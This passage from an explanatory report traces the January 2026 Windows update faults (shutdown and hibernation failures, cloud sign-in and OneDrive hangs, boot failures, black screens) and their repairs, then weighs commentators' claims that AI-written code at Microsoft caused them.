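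Microsoft fully repaired the fault in version 23H2 with *February 10, 2026—KB5075941 (OS Build 22631.6649)* (2026), the next regular Patch Tuesday update, released 28 days after the faulty one. The first repair had fixed some PCs with Secure Launch after four days if their administrators used the Catalog, or after 11 if they relied on Windows Update. Neither emergency update fixed the VSM machines, which had the fault until the February update.

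Windows 10 and the server versions had a different timetable. Microsoft's *January 24, 2026—KB5078129 (OS Builds 19045.6812 and 19044.6812) Out-of-band* (2026) repaired the cloud storage fault on Windows 10 but not the shutdown fault, which Microsoft added to the page as a known issue a week later. Microsoft added the shutdown fault to the Windows Server 2022 page, *January 24, 2026—KB5078136 (OS Build 20348.4651) Out-of-band* (2026), on 6 February, according to its change log, four days before the repair.

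| Version | January update with the fault | Microsoft lists the fault for this version | Full repair, 10 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 11, version 23H2 | KB5073455 | 15 January | KB5075941 |
| Windows 10, version 22H2, and Enterprise LTSC 2021 | KB5073724 | 31 January | KB5075912 |
| Windows Server 2022 | KB5073457 | 6 February | KB5075906 |

These dates are easy to miss in the final notices. In the one for Server 2022, Microsoft lists the issue as opened on 15 January, the same date as for Windows 11. But the Windows 11 notice listed only version 23H2 and no servers when Winaero (2026) repeated it on the day of the first repair, and it still had "Server: None" after its update of 3 February. An administrator of an affected server would have found no warning for about three weeks, although the final notice suggests there was one from the start.

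### Which PCs had the fault

This fault could not have affected most people with a Windows 11 PC. Versions 24H2 and 25H2, the current releases for home users at the time, did not have it. Microsoft had stopped updating the Home and Pro editions of 23H2 in November 2025, and it offered KB5073455 only for the Enterprise and IoT editions. IoT editions run on special-purpose devices such as shop tills and information screens. Microsoft's support page for the update has "all editions" at the top, but this seems to be a standard label.

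Within those editions, the fault affected only PCs with certain hardware. Microsoft ruled out machines with AMD and ARM64 processors. Among Intel processors, Secure Launch works only on the vPro line, made mainly for businesses, starting with the Coffee Lake generation. The PC must also have a TPM 2.0 chip and firmware that supports TXT. Microsoft turns Secure Launch on by default only on "Secured-core" PCs, a class of business machines with extra protection against firmware attacks. On other suitable PCs, an administrator has to enable it.

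Microsoft's final list of affected systems is longer than the one it began with:

- Windows 11, version 23H2
- Windows 10, version 22H2
- Windows 10 Enterprise LTSC 2021 and LTSC 2019, which are editions with long-term support
- Windows Server 2022 and Windows Server 2019

For Windows 10, the notice does not limit the fault to business editions. Ordinary support for Windows 10 had ended in October 2025, but customers in the Extended Security Updates (ESU) program still received monthly fixes. Someone with the Pro edition on a former company laptop might therefore have had the fault, though such cases were probably rare. Microsoft's *Windows 10, version 22H2 known issues and notifications* limits the problem on that version to Secure Launch-capable PCs with VSM enabled, again excluding AMD and ARM64.

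Nobody seems to have published a count of the affected PCs. Microsoft wrote only of "some" devices, and the press reports contained no estimate. The number of forum posts is not a reliable guide, because one post may represent a single laptop or a company's whole fleet. The hardware requirements do not yield a figure either, since Microsoft does not publish how many PCs run VSM on suitable Intel processors, and the fault affected only some of those.

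Many headlines made the fault seem broader than it was. Neither Slashdot's *Patch Tuesday Update Makes Windows PCs Refuse To Shut Down*, which carried a report from The Register, nor ITdaily's *Windows 11 computers refuse to shut down after January update* (2026) named the affected version in its title. Both gave it in the text, and ITdaily also gave the editions. Engadget's *Microsoft issues emergency fix after a security update left some Windows 11* (2026) wrote "some" devices, but its opening sentence addressed anyone who had recently been unable to shut down a Windows 11 device, and for nearly all such readers the cause would have been something else.

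Slashdot's summary also listed restarting among the functions that could fail, whereas Microsoft said that affected PCs restarted when they should have turned off. Some users described machines that stayed on. These descriptions may refer to the same fault, because a PC that restarts as its owner walks away will be at the sign-in screen when the owner returns, much as if it had stayed on.

TechRepublic's *Windows Shutdown Bug Spreads to Windows 10, Microsoft Confirms* (2026) makes the subtler mistake of describing the fault as spreading to Windows 10. The fault had been in the Windows 10 update since 13 January, and Microsoft recognised it there about two and a half weeks later.

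The harm from the fault depended on the machine. Harper, in *Windows 11 Update Breaks Shutdown On Some PCs, Here's The Workaround*, called it relatively minor for a Windows update fault and expected the most trouble on low-power IoT devices that hibernate for long periods, some on company laptops, and little on desktop PCs. That seems a fair judgement for one machine. A laptop that restarts inside a bag will run down its battery, and its owner can lose work that should have been saved to disk. The same nuisance every evening would be more serious for a company with thousands of laptops.

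### Workarounds and administrators' tests

Microsoft's first notice included a workaround for shutting down. Users could type `shutdown /s /t 0` in the Command Prompt window, which shuts the computer down immediately. There was no workaround for hibernation. Microsoft advised people to save their work and shut down fully when they had finished, so that the battery would not run out, heise online and Harper reported.

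Fast Startup, a Windows setting that makes the next start quicker, may explain why a typed command worked where the Start menu failed. With it on, choosing "Shut down" from the menu saves part of the system to disk, much as hibernation does, while the typed command shuts Windows down completely. If the fault lay in the steps that hibernation and Fast Startup share, the command would avoid it. But Microsoft did not give this explanation, and the command did not work for everyone.

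The best accounts of its failure come from individual users in two discussions on Microsoft's support forum. Nobody appears to have checked their reports, and the users may have had different faults with the same symptom. Still, several of them tested one change at a time and recorded what happened.

On 20 January, Loganathan R (2026) wrote in *Windows 11 23H2 Not getting shutdown* that neither the menu nor the command worked after the first repair. An adviser on the forum suggested turning off Secure Launch by setting the registry value SecureLaunch to zero. Loganathan R replied that he had created a value called "SecureChannel" and that nothing had changed. Unless he mistyped the name in his reply, he had not tried the suggestion.

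Two other people in the discussion found ways to make their machines shut down. Tobias Metz removed the January update and the first repair from an HP laptop, and it worked again, but this also removed that month's security fixes. Zero Day Initiative's *The January 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) lists one flaw fixed that month that attackers were already exploiting. Robert Kennington turned off Secure Boot in the firmware settings, and his PC then shut down normally. However, he first had to find the recovery key for its encrypted disk, and the fault returned when he turned Secure Boot on again. He ruled this out as a solution for his organisation. His result does not show that Secure Boot caused the fault, because turning it off may also have disabled other protections that rely on it.

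The most detailed test was on a Dell Latitude 5450, a business laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 7 165U processor. Akki (2026), in *Ongoing issues with shutting down laptop after cumulative update (KB5073455) Windows 11*, reported on 23 January that four measures had failed: installing the first repair, turning off Secure Launch in the registry, turning off TXT in the firmware settings, and entering Microsoft's command. The laptop shut down only after he also turned off VT for Direct I/O, an Intel technology that controls which parts of memory an attached device can reach. He could not disable this option in the firmware while TXT was on.

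Without TXT, an Intel processor cannot carry out the central step of Secure Launch. If Akki's setting took effect, the laptop was failing to shut down even though Secure Launch had not run, so something else must have been enough to cause the fault. A week later Microsoft announced that PCs capable of Secure Launch could fail if they had VSM enabled. The hypervisor can use VT for Direct I/O, among other hardware functions, to protect isolated memory, so turning it off may have stopped VSM from starting or changed how it ran. These are one user's notes on one laptop, but they agree well with what Microsoft later found.

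A forum moderator recommended leaving the two options off until Microsoft released a fix. That was reasonable for a laptop that would not turn off, but it removed protection against attacks through the firmware and attached devices. An organisation with many laptops would also have had to change the settings on each one and later restore them.

A user in the same discussion wrote that the February update had "finally fixed it". On about the same day, another reported success after turning hibernation off and on again and then checking that Fast Startup was enabled. These steps may have helped, but she did not say whether the PC already had the February update, which would also explain the fix.

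### What may have caused it

Microsoft named the features involved but does not seem to have published which change broke shutdown or why. Its final notices describe the symptom, the affected systems and the repair. Liam Samuel, a forum user, wrote on 29 January that according to Microsoft the fault depended on the hardware, and that the company was testing a repair with PC manufacturers, but he did not link to a statement. Akki suspected a conflict with recent Intel microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, because the Latitude was newer than most of his company's machines. He had no direct evidence, and Microsoft's list of changes in KB5073455 does not mention microcode.

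That list is in Microsoft's *January 13, 2026—KB5073455 (OS Build 22631.6491)* (2026). Most of the entries have no obvious connection with shutting down. Microsoft removed four old modem drivers, restricted how some programs fill in passwords, updated a database component, and fixed crashes during typing and a failure in remote desktop connections. The entry closest to startup concerns Secure Boot, for which Microsoft added data to identify PCs ready to receive new certificates automatically. Nothing in the description suggests that this changed how a PC turns off.

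The security fixes are better candidates. Microsoft does not describe them individually on the support page, but Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports security flaws, counted 112 new flaws across Microsoft's products that month. Several were in the same layers of Windows as the fault. Two were in enclaves, protected areas that programs can use for their own secrets, and two more were elsewhere in virtualization-based security (VBS), Microsoft's name for the protections that rely on the hypervisor. Others were in Hyper-V and in a small program that handles TPM secrets inside the isolated memory. Any of these fixes could have had a side effect on shutdown. For two of them, Microsoft's advisories allow a comparison between the systems that received the fix and those that had the fault.

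The closest match by subject is the fix for CVE-2026-20962, a flaw in DRTM. CVE numbers come from a public catalogue of security flaws. The code used a resource before setting its initial contents, so leftover data could leak to an attacker who already had high privileges on the PC. Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-20962* (2026) rates the flaw "Important" and considers attacks on it less likely. The table in STAR Labs' *Dynamic Root of Trust for Measurement (DRTM)* (2026) shows which update packages contained the fix. The fix was in the January updates for every system on Microsoft's final list of those with the shutdown fault.

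The fix was also in the updates for versions 24H2 and 25H2 and for Windows Server 2025, none of which had the fault, and in packages for ARM64 machines. It therefore cannot explain the fault by itself. It would have to interact with something else, such as code that only Intel machines use and that differs between older and newer versions of Windows.

Windows build numbers, which rise with newer generations of the code, give some support for a difference of that kind. All the systems with the fault have build numbers from 17763 to 22631, while the other systems that received the DRTM fix start at 25398. The fault was therefore confined to the older versions. This could have happened because engineers made a mistake when adapting the fix to those versions, or because the older code already contained a weakness that the fix exposed. The pattern would equally fit some other change to the same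 versions.

CVE-2026-20876 attracted more attention at the time. An attacker who exploited this flaw in a VBS enclave could reach Virtual Trust Level 2. Windows uses trust levels to separate ordinary code, at level 0, from the more protected code that VSM isolates. Zero Day Initiative called level 2 the most privileged at present and could not recall an earlier fix for a flaw that let attackers move to a higher level. A fix this deep in the system might well disturb VSM.

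According to Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-20876* (2026), the fix went to Windows 11 versions 23H2, 24H2 and 25H2, Windows Server 2025 and the 23H2 release of Windows Server. Windows 10, Server 2019 and Server 2022 also had the fault but did not receive the fix, so it cannot explain their failures. It could still have contributed on Windows 11, because the failure that Microsoft repaired on 17 January appears only in the notices for version 23H2, while the VSM failure appears in the notices for all the affected systems. There may have been two mistakes, or one that Microsoft at first repaired only in part.

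Microsoft repaired the shutdown fault by releasing new packages, and its notices on the fault do not mention Known Issue Rollback. This is weak evidence that a security fix caused the fault, since security fixes generally have no rollback switch. Some ordinary changes have no switch either, and Microsoft did offer businesses a rollback policy to work around the unwanted password prompts that followed a security fix in August 2025. Microsoft also labels each entry in its release notes with the area of the change. It labelled the repair of 17 January "Power & Battery" and the one of 10 February, as a user quoted it in Akki's discussion, "OS Security". The labels may describe the symptom in one case and the faulty component in the other.

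Outsiders could narrow the search further by comparing the file lists that Microsoft publishes for the January update and for its first repair, released only four days later. The comparison would show which components changed, although some of the changes would come from the remote sign-in fix in the same package. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for this fault. Even a precise match would show only which files Microsoft repaired, not whether a person or an AI tool wrote the faulty lines.

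## The other faults in the January 2026 updates

Home users on versions 24H2 and 25H2 of Windows 11 did not have the shutdown fault, but they could run into the other faults of January 2026. Microsoft released a separate package for those versions, KB5074109. Microsoft's *January 13, 2026—KB5074109 (OS Builds 26200.7623 and 26100.7623)* (2026) does not list a shutdown fault. The package for version 23H2 had the shutdown fault and two of the other faults described here.

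Microsoft confirmed three other faults that month. The evidence for the black screens comes from users, the press and an employee of Nvidia, which makes graphics processors. The main record of the sign-in and cloud file faults is *Resolved issues*, Microsoft's public list for version 25H2.

| Fault | Versions | Acknowledged by Microsoft | Repair for 24H2 and 25H2 | Cause Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
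| Failed sign-ins to Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 | Windows 11 23H2, 24H2 and 25H2; several editions of Windows 10; Server 2019, 2022 and 2025 | 14 January | KB5077744, 17 January; KB5078127, 24 January | A regression in the security update, without details |
| Programs hanging on files in cloud storage | Windows 11 23H2, 24H2 and 25H2; several editions of Windows 10; Server 2019, 2022, 23H2 and 2025 | 15 January for Outlook, 20 January for other programs | KB5078127, 24 January | None |
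| PCs that would not start | Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2 | About 23 January, to business customers | KB5077181, 10 February | An earlier failure to install the December 2025 update |
| Black screens and graphics glitches | Reports from 24H2 and 25H2 | Not confirmed | Unclear | None |

### Failed sign-ins to cloud PCs

Azure Virtual Desktop and Windows 365 are Microsoft services that run Windows desktops in data centres. Employees connect to them over the internet, often through a program called Windows App. After the January update, the user name and password prompt could fail on the employee's own PC, ending the connection before the remote desktop appeared but leaving the data on it unharmed.

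TechRadar's *Unable to access Microsoft Cloud PC?* dated the start of the trouble to about 7 p.m. UTC on 13 January, an hour after Microsoft's usual release time. Microsoft posted a public notice less than 14 hours later. It told the news site Windows Latest that its automated monitoring had detected a rise in failed connections, and that a security update had "introduced a regression" (Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5074109 issues* (2026)). Microsoft runs the services these PCs connect to, so it could see the failures without waiting for complaints. That may be why it acknowledged this fault sooner than any other that month.

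Microsoft first offered businesses a Known Issue Rollback policy that switched off the faulty change. Users could also connect through a web browser or the older Remote Desktop program. On 17 January, Microsoft released KB5077744, an out-of-band update for versions 24H2 and 25H2. According to Microsoft's *January 17, 2026—KB5077744 (OS Builds 26200.7627 and 26100.7627) Out-of-band* (2026), it contained everything in KB5074109 and one further fix, for the sign-in problem. Microsoft's *Out-of-band update to address issues* (2026), a notice to administrators from the same day, lists it as one of six packages that together covered Windows 10, Windows 11 and the server versions. All six were available only from the Update Catalog, so PCs that relied on Windows Update had to wait another week.

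### The restriction on filling in credentials

The January updates also deliberately changed how Windows accepts passwords. Its sign-in windows now take input only from a physical keyboard or another trusted local source, such as an approved accessibility program or a program with administrator rights. They ignore input from ordinary programs and remote users. Microsoft made the change to fix CVE-2026-20824, a security hole that involved untrusted programs sending such input.

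The restriction broke some legitimate work. For example, a technician helping an employee through screen sharing in Microsoft Teams may no longer be able to type a password into the employee's PC, and scripts that sign in automatically can stall. Microsoft's *New behavior restricting certain applications to autofill credentials* (2026) advised software makers to adapt their programs. Until they did, administrators could run those programs with administrator rights, but only in tightly controlled settings. Microsoft published this explanation on 12 February and added the restriction to its release notes the same day. For the previous 30 days, administrators whose support tools had stopped working could not have learned from the notes that the restriction was intentional.

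Microsoft has not linked the sign-in failures to this restriction. Its explanation of the restriction does not mention Azure Virtual Desktop or Windows 365, and its notice about the sign-in failures gives no cause.

A link is still plausible. Both problems concern the prompt for credentials, and Microsoft applied the restriction to every version of Windows that it lists as having the sign-in failures. Another possible cause is a fix in KB5074109 for a different connection failure in Azure Virtual Desktop, but Microsoft does not list that fix for version 23H2, which also had the sign-in failures. The restriction is the only change Microsoft describes for both packages that involves credentials.

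There is also evidence against a connection. The 17 January repair restored sign-ins but left the restriction in force. Microsoft could also switch off the faulty change with a rollback policy, which it generally cannot do with a security fix. Windows Latest published the contents of the policy file, which turns off a single change identified only by a ten-digit number. If the restriction caused the failures, Microsoft presumably corrected a side effect and kept the rule, much as it narrowed the rule behind the unwanted password prompts in August 2025. The cause could equally be a change that Microsoft never described.

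### Files in OneDrive and Dropbox

The first reports of this fault were about classic Outlook, the older desktop version of Microsoft's email program. It froze, or seemed to close but kept running in the background, so users could not open it again until they ended the process or restarted the PC. Some sent messages did not appear in the Sent Items folder, and Outlook downloaded old messages a second time. Many affected users had POP email accounts, an older kind that downloads messages to the PC. Microsoft acknowledged the Outlook problem on 15 January, according to Tech Newsday's *Windows 11 update triggers Outlook crashes for some users* (2026).

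On the evening of 20 January, Microsoft opened a broader notice saying that programs could hang or show errors when they opened or saved files in cloud-backed storage such as OneDrive or Dropbox. This included Outlook, which can keep mail in a PST file, a single large file on the PC, because some users had theirs in a OneDrive folder. The early focus on Outlook had been misleading. Microsoft fixed the problem in Windows itself and labelled the fix "File System", although Windows Latest had still thought on 17 January that an Outlook update might solve it. Microsoft did not say which change had caused the fault.

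Until Microsoft fixed the problem, it advised people to read their mail in a web browser. They could also move their PST files out of OneDrive, which Microsoft admitted was complicated, or remove the January update. Windows Latest (2026) pointed out that removing the update would also undo more than 100 security fixes. Some people could not remove it because Windows stopped the removal with an error, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft urges uninstalling the update KB5074109 after bug reports on Windows 11* (2026).

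Microsoft repaired the fault on 24 January with KB5078127. Microsoft's *January 24, 2026—KB5078127 (OS Builds 26200.7628 and 26100.7628) Out-of-band* (2026) explains that the package also contained the sign-in repair of 17 January, so a PC needed only this package. Windows Update offered it on the same terms as that day's package for version 23H2, so a home user who never opened the update settings could have kept the fault until the regular February update, which included the repair. Microsoft's *Classic Outlook profiles with POP accounts and PSTs hang after Windows updates* (2026) recommends repairing the Outlook profile if mail still does not synchronise after the update, and the PST file if its folders will not open.

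The Independent's *Microsoft issues emergency Windows 11 fix after computers fail to shut down* called the Outlook problem far more widespread than the shutdown fault. It gave no figures, but the range of versions affected makes this likely. Opinions differed on how many home users had the problem. Microsoft said that classic Outlook mostly comes with business licences and is missing from most home PCs, while Tech Newsday described POP accounts as common among home users and small businesses. Home users without Outlook could also encounter the fault in any program that saved to OneDrive.

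### PCs that would not start

In the month's most serious fault, which Microsoft publicized least, some PCs failed to start after the January update. On about 23 January, Microsoft told business customers that it had "a limited number of reports" of the problem. The PCs stopped at a black screen with the code UNMOUNTABLE_BOOT_VOLUME, which means that Windows cannot open the part of the disk it starts from. According to Microsoft's notice, as quoted by Windows Latest (2026), all the reports concerned physical, not virtual, machines with version 24H2 or 25H2.

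Microsoft put the notice in a portal for business customers, and someone made it public by posting it on the AskWoody forum. HotHardware's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11's January Update Is Bricking Some PCs* reported that the company did not know at that point whether a Windows update was to blame. The fault is missing from both Microsoft's public list of resolved issues for version 25H2 and an earlier copy of its public status page, *Windows 11, version 25H2 known issues and notifications*.

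By 29 January Microsoft had traced the failures to some PCs' unsuccessful attempts to install the December 2025 security update. Windows had undone the partial installation but left these PCs in what Microsoft called an "improper state". They could still work normally for weeks, but might not start again if they then tried to install another update. Both Windows Latest (2026) and PC Gamer's *Microsoft says the Windows 11 boot failure bug is linked to another* quoted this explanation.

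Microsoft did not describe the improper state. Windows Latest guessed, reasonably, that some startup settings, drivers or installation records had been only partly changed. Microsoft was still investigating why the December installations had failed and how PCs got into the improper state. The January update triggered the problem on these machines, but the underlying cause may have been the December update, the code that undoes a failed installation, or something unusual about the PCs themselves.

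Windows Latest reported that Microsoft had found the problem only on commercial PCs and that most home users would not run into it, although KB5074109 went to every edition. Microsoft has not said how many PCs were affected.

In late January Microsoft was preparing what it called a partial resolution. It would prevent more PCs in the improper state from failing when they installed an update, but it would not stop PCs from entering that state or repair those that had already failed. Windows Latest wrote that Microsoft had already deployed this fix, but in the statement it quoted, Microsoft said it was still working on the fix. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft Releases Fix for Windows 11 Black Screen and Boot Failure* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, reported on 17 February that the regular update of 10 February, KB5077181, had resolved the problem. Notebookcheck attributed the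 same claim to Microsoft. Microsoft's *February 10, 2026—KB5077181 (OS Builds 26200.7840 and 26100.7840)* (2026), the public page for that update, does not mention the fix.

A PC that cannot start cannot install an update, so its owner had to use the Windows Recovery Environment, a set of repair tools that can run when Windows does not, or in the worst case reinstall Windows.

### Black screens

People used "black screen" for several problems that January. The startup failure showed a black screen because Microsoft had recently changed the Windows crash screen from blue to black. For other users, the desktop wallpaper turned black, which they could fix in the settings. The reports that drew the most attention were of screens that went dark for a few seconds while the PC was in use.

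On 17 January Windows Latest reported these short blackouts on a small number of PCs with Nvidia or AMD graphics, and said that the update did not slow down games. By 3 February the same site was reporting lower frame rates and stray rectangles in games such as Forza Horizon (*Nvidia is looking into gaming issues after Windows 11 KB5074109*, 2026). One user on Nvidia's forum reported losing 10 to 20 frames per second and regaining them after removing the update. An Nvidia employee named Manuel replied that the company was investigating, and that removing the update seemed to be the only remedy he knew of.

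Such tests are better evidence than timing alone because they compare the same PC with and without the update, but they are not conclusive. Uninstalling a cumulative update removes all of that month's changes at once and restarts the PC, and people whose PCs did not improve had less reason to post. Nvidia had also released two new drivers that month, as Tom's Hardware's *Yet another Windows update is wreaking havoc on gaming rigs worldwide* noted, and many users at first blamed those. The update may have exposed a weakness in a driver, in which case Microsoft's and Nvidia's code would both have contributed to the fault.

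Some of the reports probably had nothing to do with Windows. Byrd (2026), in *Black Screen After Windows 11 Update (KB5074109)*, described a screen that stayed black from the moment he turned on his PC, so that he could not see even the firmware menu. The firmware normally displays that menu before Windows loads, so a problem with the graphics card, the monitor or a cable is more likely than a Windows fault.

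Microsoft fixed a black screen problem, first in KB5074105, the optional preview update that followed, and then in the regular February update. Manuel thought the preview update had most likely cured the blackouts. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 KB5077181 fixes gaming bugs, Nvidia black screen and performance issue* (2026) called Microsoft's fix an official one for Nvidia graphics. But Microsoft's note refers to "isolated multiuser environments", typically after an upgrade of Windows, which doesn't seem to describe someone playing games alone at home. The note doesn't mention Nvidia or KB5074109. Windows Latest also acknowledged that a newer Nvidia driver might have cured the glitches in Forza Horizon 5.

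The updates also drew a few smaller complaints. Windows Latest found in its own tests that File Explorer ignored custom folder names set in a file called desktop.ini, and it reported that some older PCs could no longer go to sleep. In late January it said Microsoft had acknowledged neither fault. Citrix, which makes remote access software, did acknowledge that the update had broken one of its remote desktop functions.

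## How commentators blamed AI-written code, and whether the argument holds

People had been blaming AI for Windows faults for almost nine months when the January 2026 updates came out. On 30 April 2025, the day after Nadella's remark at LlamaCon, PC Gamer joked that it "could explain a few things" about recent Windows updates, such as a mysterious empty folder that was apparently essential to security, but admitted that it was unclear where the AI-written code was ending up. TweakTown said in its headline that Nadella's figure "explains a lot of things in Windows lately". Its writer, a PC enthusiast for more than 30 years, thought he could now see why the problems he had watched "over the years" never went away, though most of those years came before the AI tools.

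### A habit of blaming AI

In November 2025 Microsoft posted on X that Copilot could finish people's code before they finished their coffee. Many replies asked whether this was why updates kept breaking Windows 11. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Copilot will 'finish your code before you finish your coffee'* (2025) noted that somebody blamed AI under almost every post about a faulty Windows update, and traced the habit to Nadella's figure. Because people blamed AI for nearly every fault, the same accusation in January is no evidence about that month's code.

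Many of the accusations relied on timing alone. OSnews' *Microsoft breaks Task Manager in Windows 11 hard* (2025) repeated the 30 percent figure and quoted Microsoft's notice about a fault that left Task Manager running after users closed it. A reader replied that "the bugfest started well before the AI craze". The full headline of PPC Land's *Microsoft bets on AI to rewrite Windows* (2025) went further, saying that AI's code had already broken the system. The article itself called the code and the faults only "potentially connected", on the evidence that the Start menu and other components began failing in July 2025, three months after Nadella spoke.

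*Move fast and break Windows* (2026), a list of news headlines subtitled "Shipping bugs at scale with AI", has the same weakness. The list starts in April 2025, so it includes no months from before the AI tools for comparison. Timing can even mislead people about whether an update is at fault. In August 2025, users blamed a Windows update for making their solid-state drives disappear. Microsoft investigated and found no connection, according to APH Networks' *Microsoft says SSD failures aren't caused by August Windows 11 update*.

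Critics were also already calling Microsoft "Microslop" before the shutdown fault, to mock the way it was promoting AI in all its products. "Slop" is a popular word for shoddy text, pictures and video mass-produced with AI. At the end of 2025 Nadella wrote that people needed to "get beyond the arguments of slop vs sophistication", which many took as a plea to stop using the word. "Microslop" began trending soon after Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella really wants you to stop calling AI "slop"* (2026) appeared.

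Most journalists who raised the subject that month did so lightly. In the Futurism article *As Microsoft Stuffs Windows With AI*, Landymore quoted a Reddit user's joke about the shutdown fault, "When you vibe code an OS." Vibe coding means having an AI write software from plain-language requests, with little or no reading of the code. Landymore correctly reported that the fault involved Secure Launch and affected only the business editions of version 23H2. He himself complained that Microsoft was neglecting the basics while adding AI features. HotHardware asked whether the PCs that would not start were a sign that AI shouldn't be writing "as much as 30%" of Microsoft's code, but said, "It's hard to say."

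Alfonso Maruccia was less careful in TechSpot's *Microsoft rushes out emergency updates to fix a broken Windows Patch Tuesday* (2026). He wrote that, according to Nadella, up to 30 percent of Microsoft's projects were now "vibe coded". Nadella had given a share of code, not of projects, and hadn't said that programmers accepted it without reading it. A programmer who checks a suggested line before accepting it is using AI-written code but isn't vibe coding.

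In September 2026, months after the January faults, Born's Tech and Windows World's *Are Vibe-Coding and AI-Slop the cause of Windows 11 issues* (2026) applied the accusation to new problems, including mouse pointers that lost their settings on non-English versions of Windows. Microsoft had said only that code in those versions prevented the settings from loading. The blogger took this as a sign that the company had neglected testing or left it to telemetry and AI, and he attributed the faults to vibe coding. He presented this as his own interpretation.

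### The argument in full

In late January, a Neowin (2026) opinion piece made the case at length. It conceded at the start that nobody outside Microsoft can confirm whether AI wrote any part of Windows, because the code isn't public, and that software companies have always released faulty updates. But it asked, "If not vibecoded, why vibecode shaped?" and argued that there were enough clues to take the idea seriously.

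The writer's clues were the kind of components that failed, the layoffs of 2025, Nadella's figure and Microsoft's commercial interests. Microsoft sells AI to other companies as a way to work faster. The writer argued that if Microsoft refused to use AI on its own flagship product, it would be admitting that the technology it sells to customers wasn't good enough for its own work.

To get from Nadella's remark to the January faults, one has to accept five claims:

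1. AI writes a large share of Microsoft's new code.
2. Some of that code goes into Windows.
3. Some of it went into the components that failed in January.
4. The AI-written code caused the faults, rather than other code in the same components.
5. Human programmers and reviewers would have avoided them.

### How much AI-written code reaches Windows

There is good evidence that AI writes a large share of Microsoft's new code, but no exact figure is available. Tom Warren of The Verge asked the company for one in late 2025, according to his newsletter, which survives as Digitpatrox's *How Microsoft's developers are using AI*. Amanda Silver, a vice president in Microsoft's CoreAI group, declined to give a number. She said AI now helped write and review code, generate tests and release the result, which made the lines it wrote too hard to count. Warren also suspected that any number would be bad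 for marketing because people would think it too high or too low.

Microsoft told Warren that 91 percent of its engineering teams used GitHub Copilot. A team may count as a user when only some of its members use the tool, so the share of engineers could be lower. Data from Warren's sources suggested that adoption was around half in parts of the company. By June 2026 Microsoft (2026) was reporting that over 90 percent of its developers used Copilot. None of these figures measures how much code Copilot wrote. The best public evidence of that comes from a few individual projects, such as Aspire and TypeScript Go, where Warren found Copilot to be a major contributor. Both are tools for programmers and not parts of Windows.

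The evidence about Windows itself from before the January updates is indirect. The 30 percent could have gone into many other Microsoft projects, although Neowin's writer asked where it would go if not into Windows. Silver said Microsoft had more than 100,000 repositories, and none of her examples of teams that had saved time with AI came from Windows. One example was the Xbox team, which used an agent to move its core service to a newer version of .NET, Microsoft's framework for building programs, and cut the manual work by 88 percent.

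The argument from hypocrisy suggests that Microsoft had a motive to use AI on Windows, but it doesn't show that AI wrote the faulty code. Microsoft could have used AI only for tests, documentation or code review. Still, if nine in ten engineering teams used Copilot, some of them probably worked on Windows.

In another newsletter, which survives as Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, Warren reported that Microsoft had asked the division responsible for Windows "last week" to install Claude Code. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft expands internal use of Claude Code across major engineering teams* (2026) summarised the report on 23 January, so the request went out at about the time Microsoft released the faulty updates. The code for those updates must have been finished by then, so Claude Code is unlikely to have caused the fault unless some Windows engineers had started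 using it earlier. Copilot, which Microsoft's programmers had used for years, is a more plausible cause. Warren mentioned the shutdown fault later in the same newsletter but did not connect it to Claude Code.

In *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (July 2026), Microsoft said it was building AI into how it repairs security flaws in Windows. The AI helps engineers "propose candidate fixes consistent with the surrounding code" and choose which tests to run. Microsoft was also investing in tools that would produce and check a fix from start to finish, with people still reviewing the code. This is the best official evidence that AI drafts code for Windows, but it describes work in progress six months after the shutdown fault.

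Later reports made the practice sound more settled than that. HotHardware's *Microsoft Engineer Declares Era Of Typing Code Is 'Absolutely Over'* said that agents were routinely writing security patches for Windows 11 updates. The headline of Windows Latest's *Microsoft Distinguished Engineer says typing code is absolutely over* (2026) said that Microsoft was already building Windows 11 that way, but the article itself said "We can't confirm" that AI wrote the year's improvements.

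Some AI-written code had very probably entered Windows by January 2026, at least as short suggestions that programmers accepted. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether it made up 1 percent of that month's changes or 40 percent.

### Which parts of Windows failed

No public evidence connects AI-written code with any of the components that failed in January. Neowin instead sorted the faults by how likely Microsoft was to have used AI on the code. It judged the Windows kernel "almost certainly not vibecoded", because the kernel is mostly C and C++, which AI handled less well, and because Microsoft would not take such a risk with its most important code. Neowin therefore did not blame AI for the failures to start, which are closely tied to the kernel. It placed the remaining faults in "user-facing components", where experiments would be safer. PPC Land had quoted a developer who made a similar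 distinction in December, saying that the core of the kernel was mostly fine and that the worst faults were in newer parts written in other languages.

The writer wrongly put the shutdown fault in the user-facing group. The fault involved Secure Launch and Virtual Secure Mode, which depend on the hypervisor, a layer beneath the kernel. If Microsoft would not trust AI with the kernel, it probably would not have trusted it with the layer that protects the kernel's secrets. Users noticed the fault when they clicked "Shut down", but a fault often appears far from the code that causes it. The article also listed the fault under KB5074109, although Microsoft released that package only for versions without the fault.

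The Outlook freezes may be in the wrong group too. Microsoft labelled their fix "File System", and much of the Windows file system runs in the kernel. Removing these two faults leaves only the failed sign-ins and some programs, such as Notepad and Snipping Tool, that would not open on the writer's list.

The exemption for the kernel is doubtful. Nadella said in April 2025 that AI was worse at C++ than at Python, but the tools improved quickly, and a programmer can accept a one-line suggestion in C as easily as in any other language. So "almost certainly" is too strong. Dropping the exemption makes it possible that AI contributed to the shutdown fault, but it also removes the only proposed way to tell AI's faults from other faults.

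By January 2026, version 23H2 was an old release that received mostly fixes, many adapted from newer versions. Silver said Microsoft's developers used agents for monotonous work such as fixing bugs, and adapting a fix to an older release sounds like that kind of work. But programmers were making mistakes in such work long before they had agents.

### The chance that AI wrote a given fault

Suppose AI wrote some of the changes in the January updates. The chance that it wrote the one behind a given fault depends on *s*, the share of changes that AI wrote, and *r*, the fault rate of those changes divided by the fault rate of other changes.

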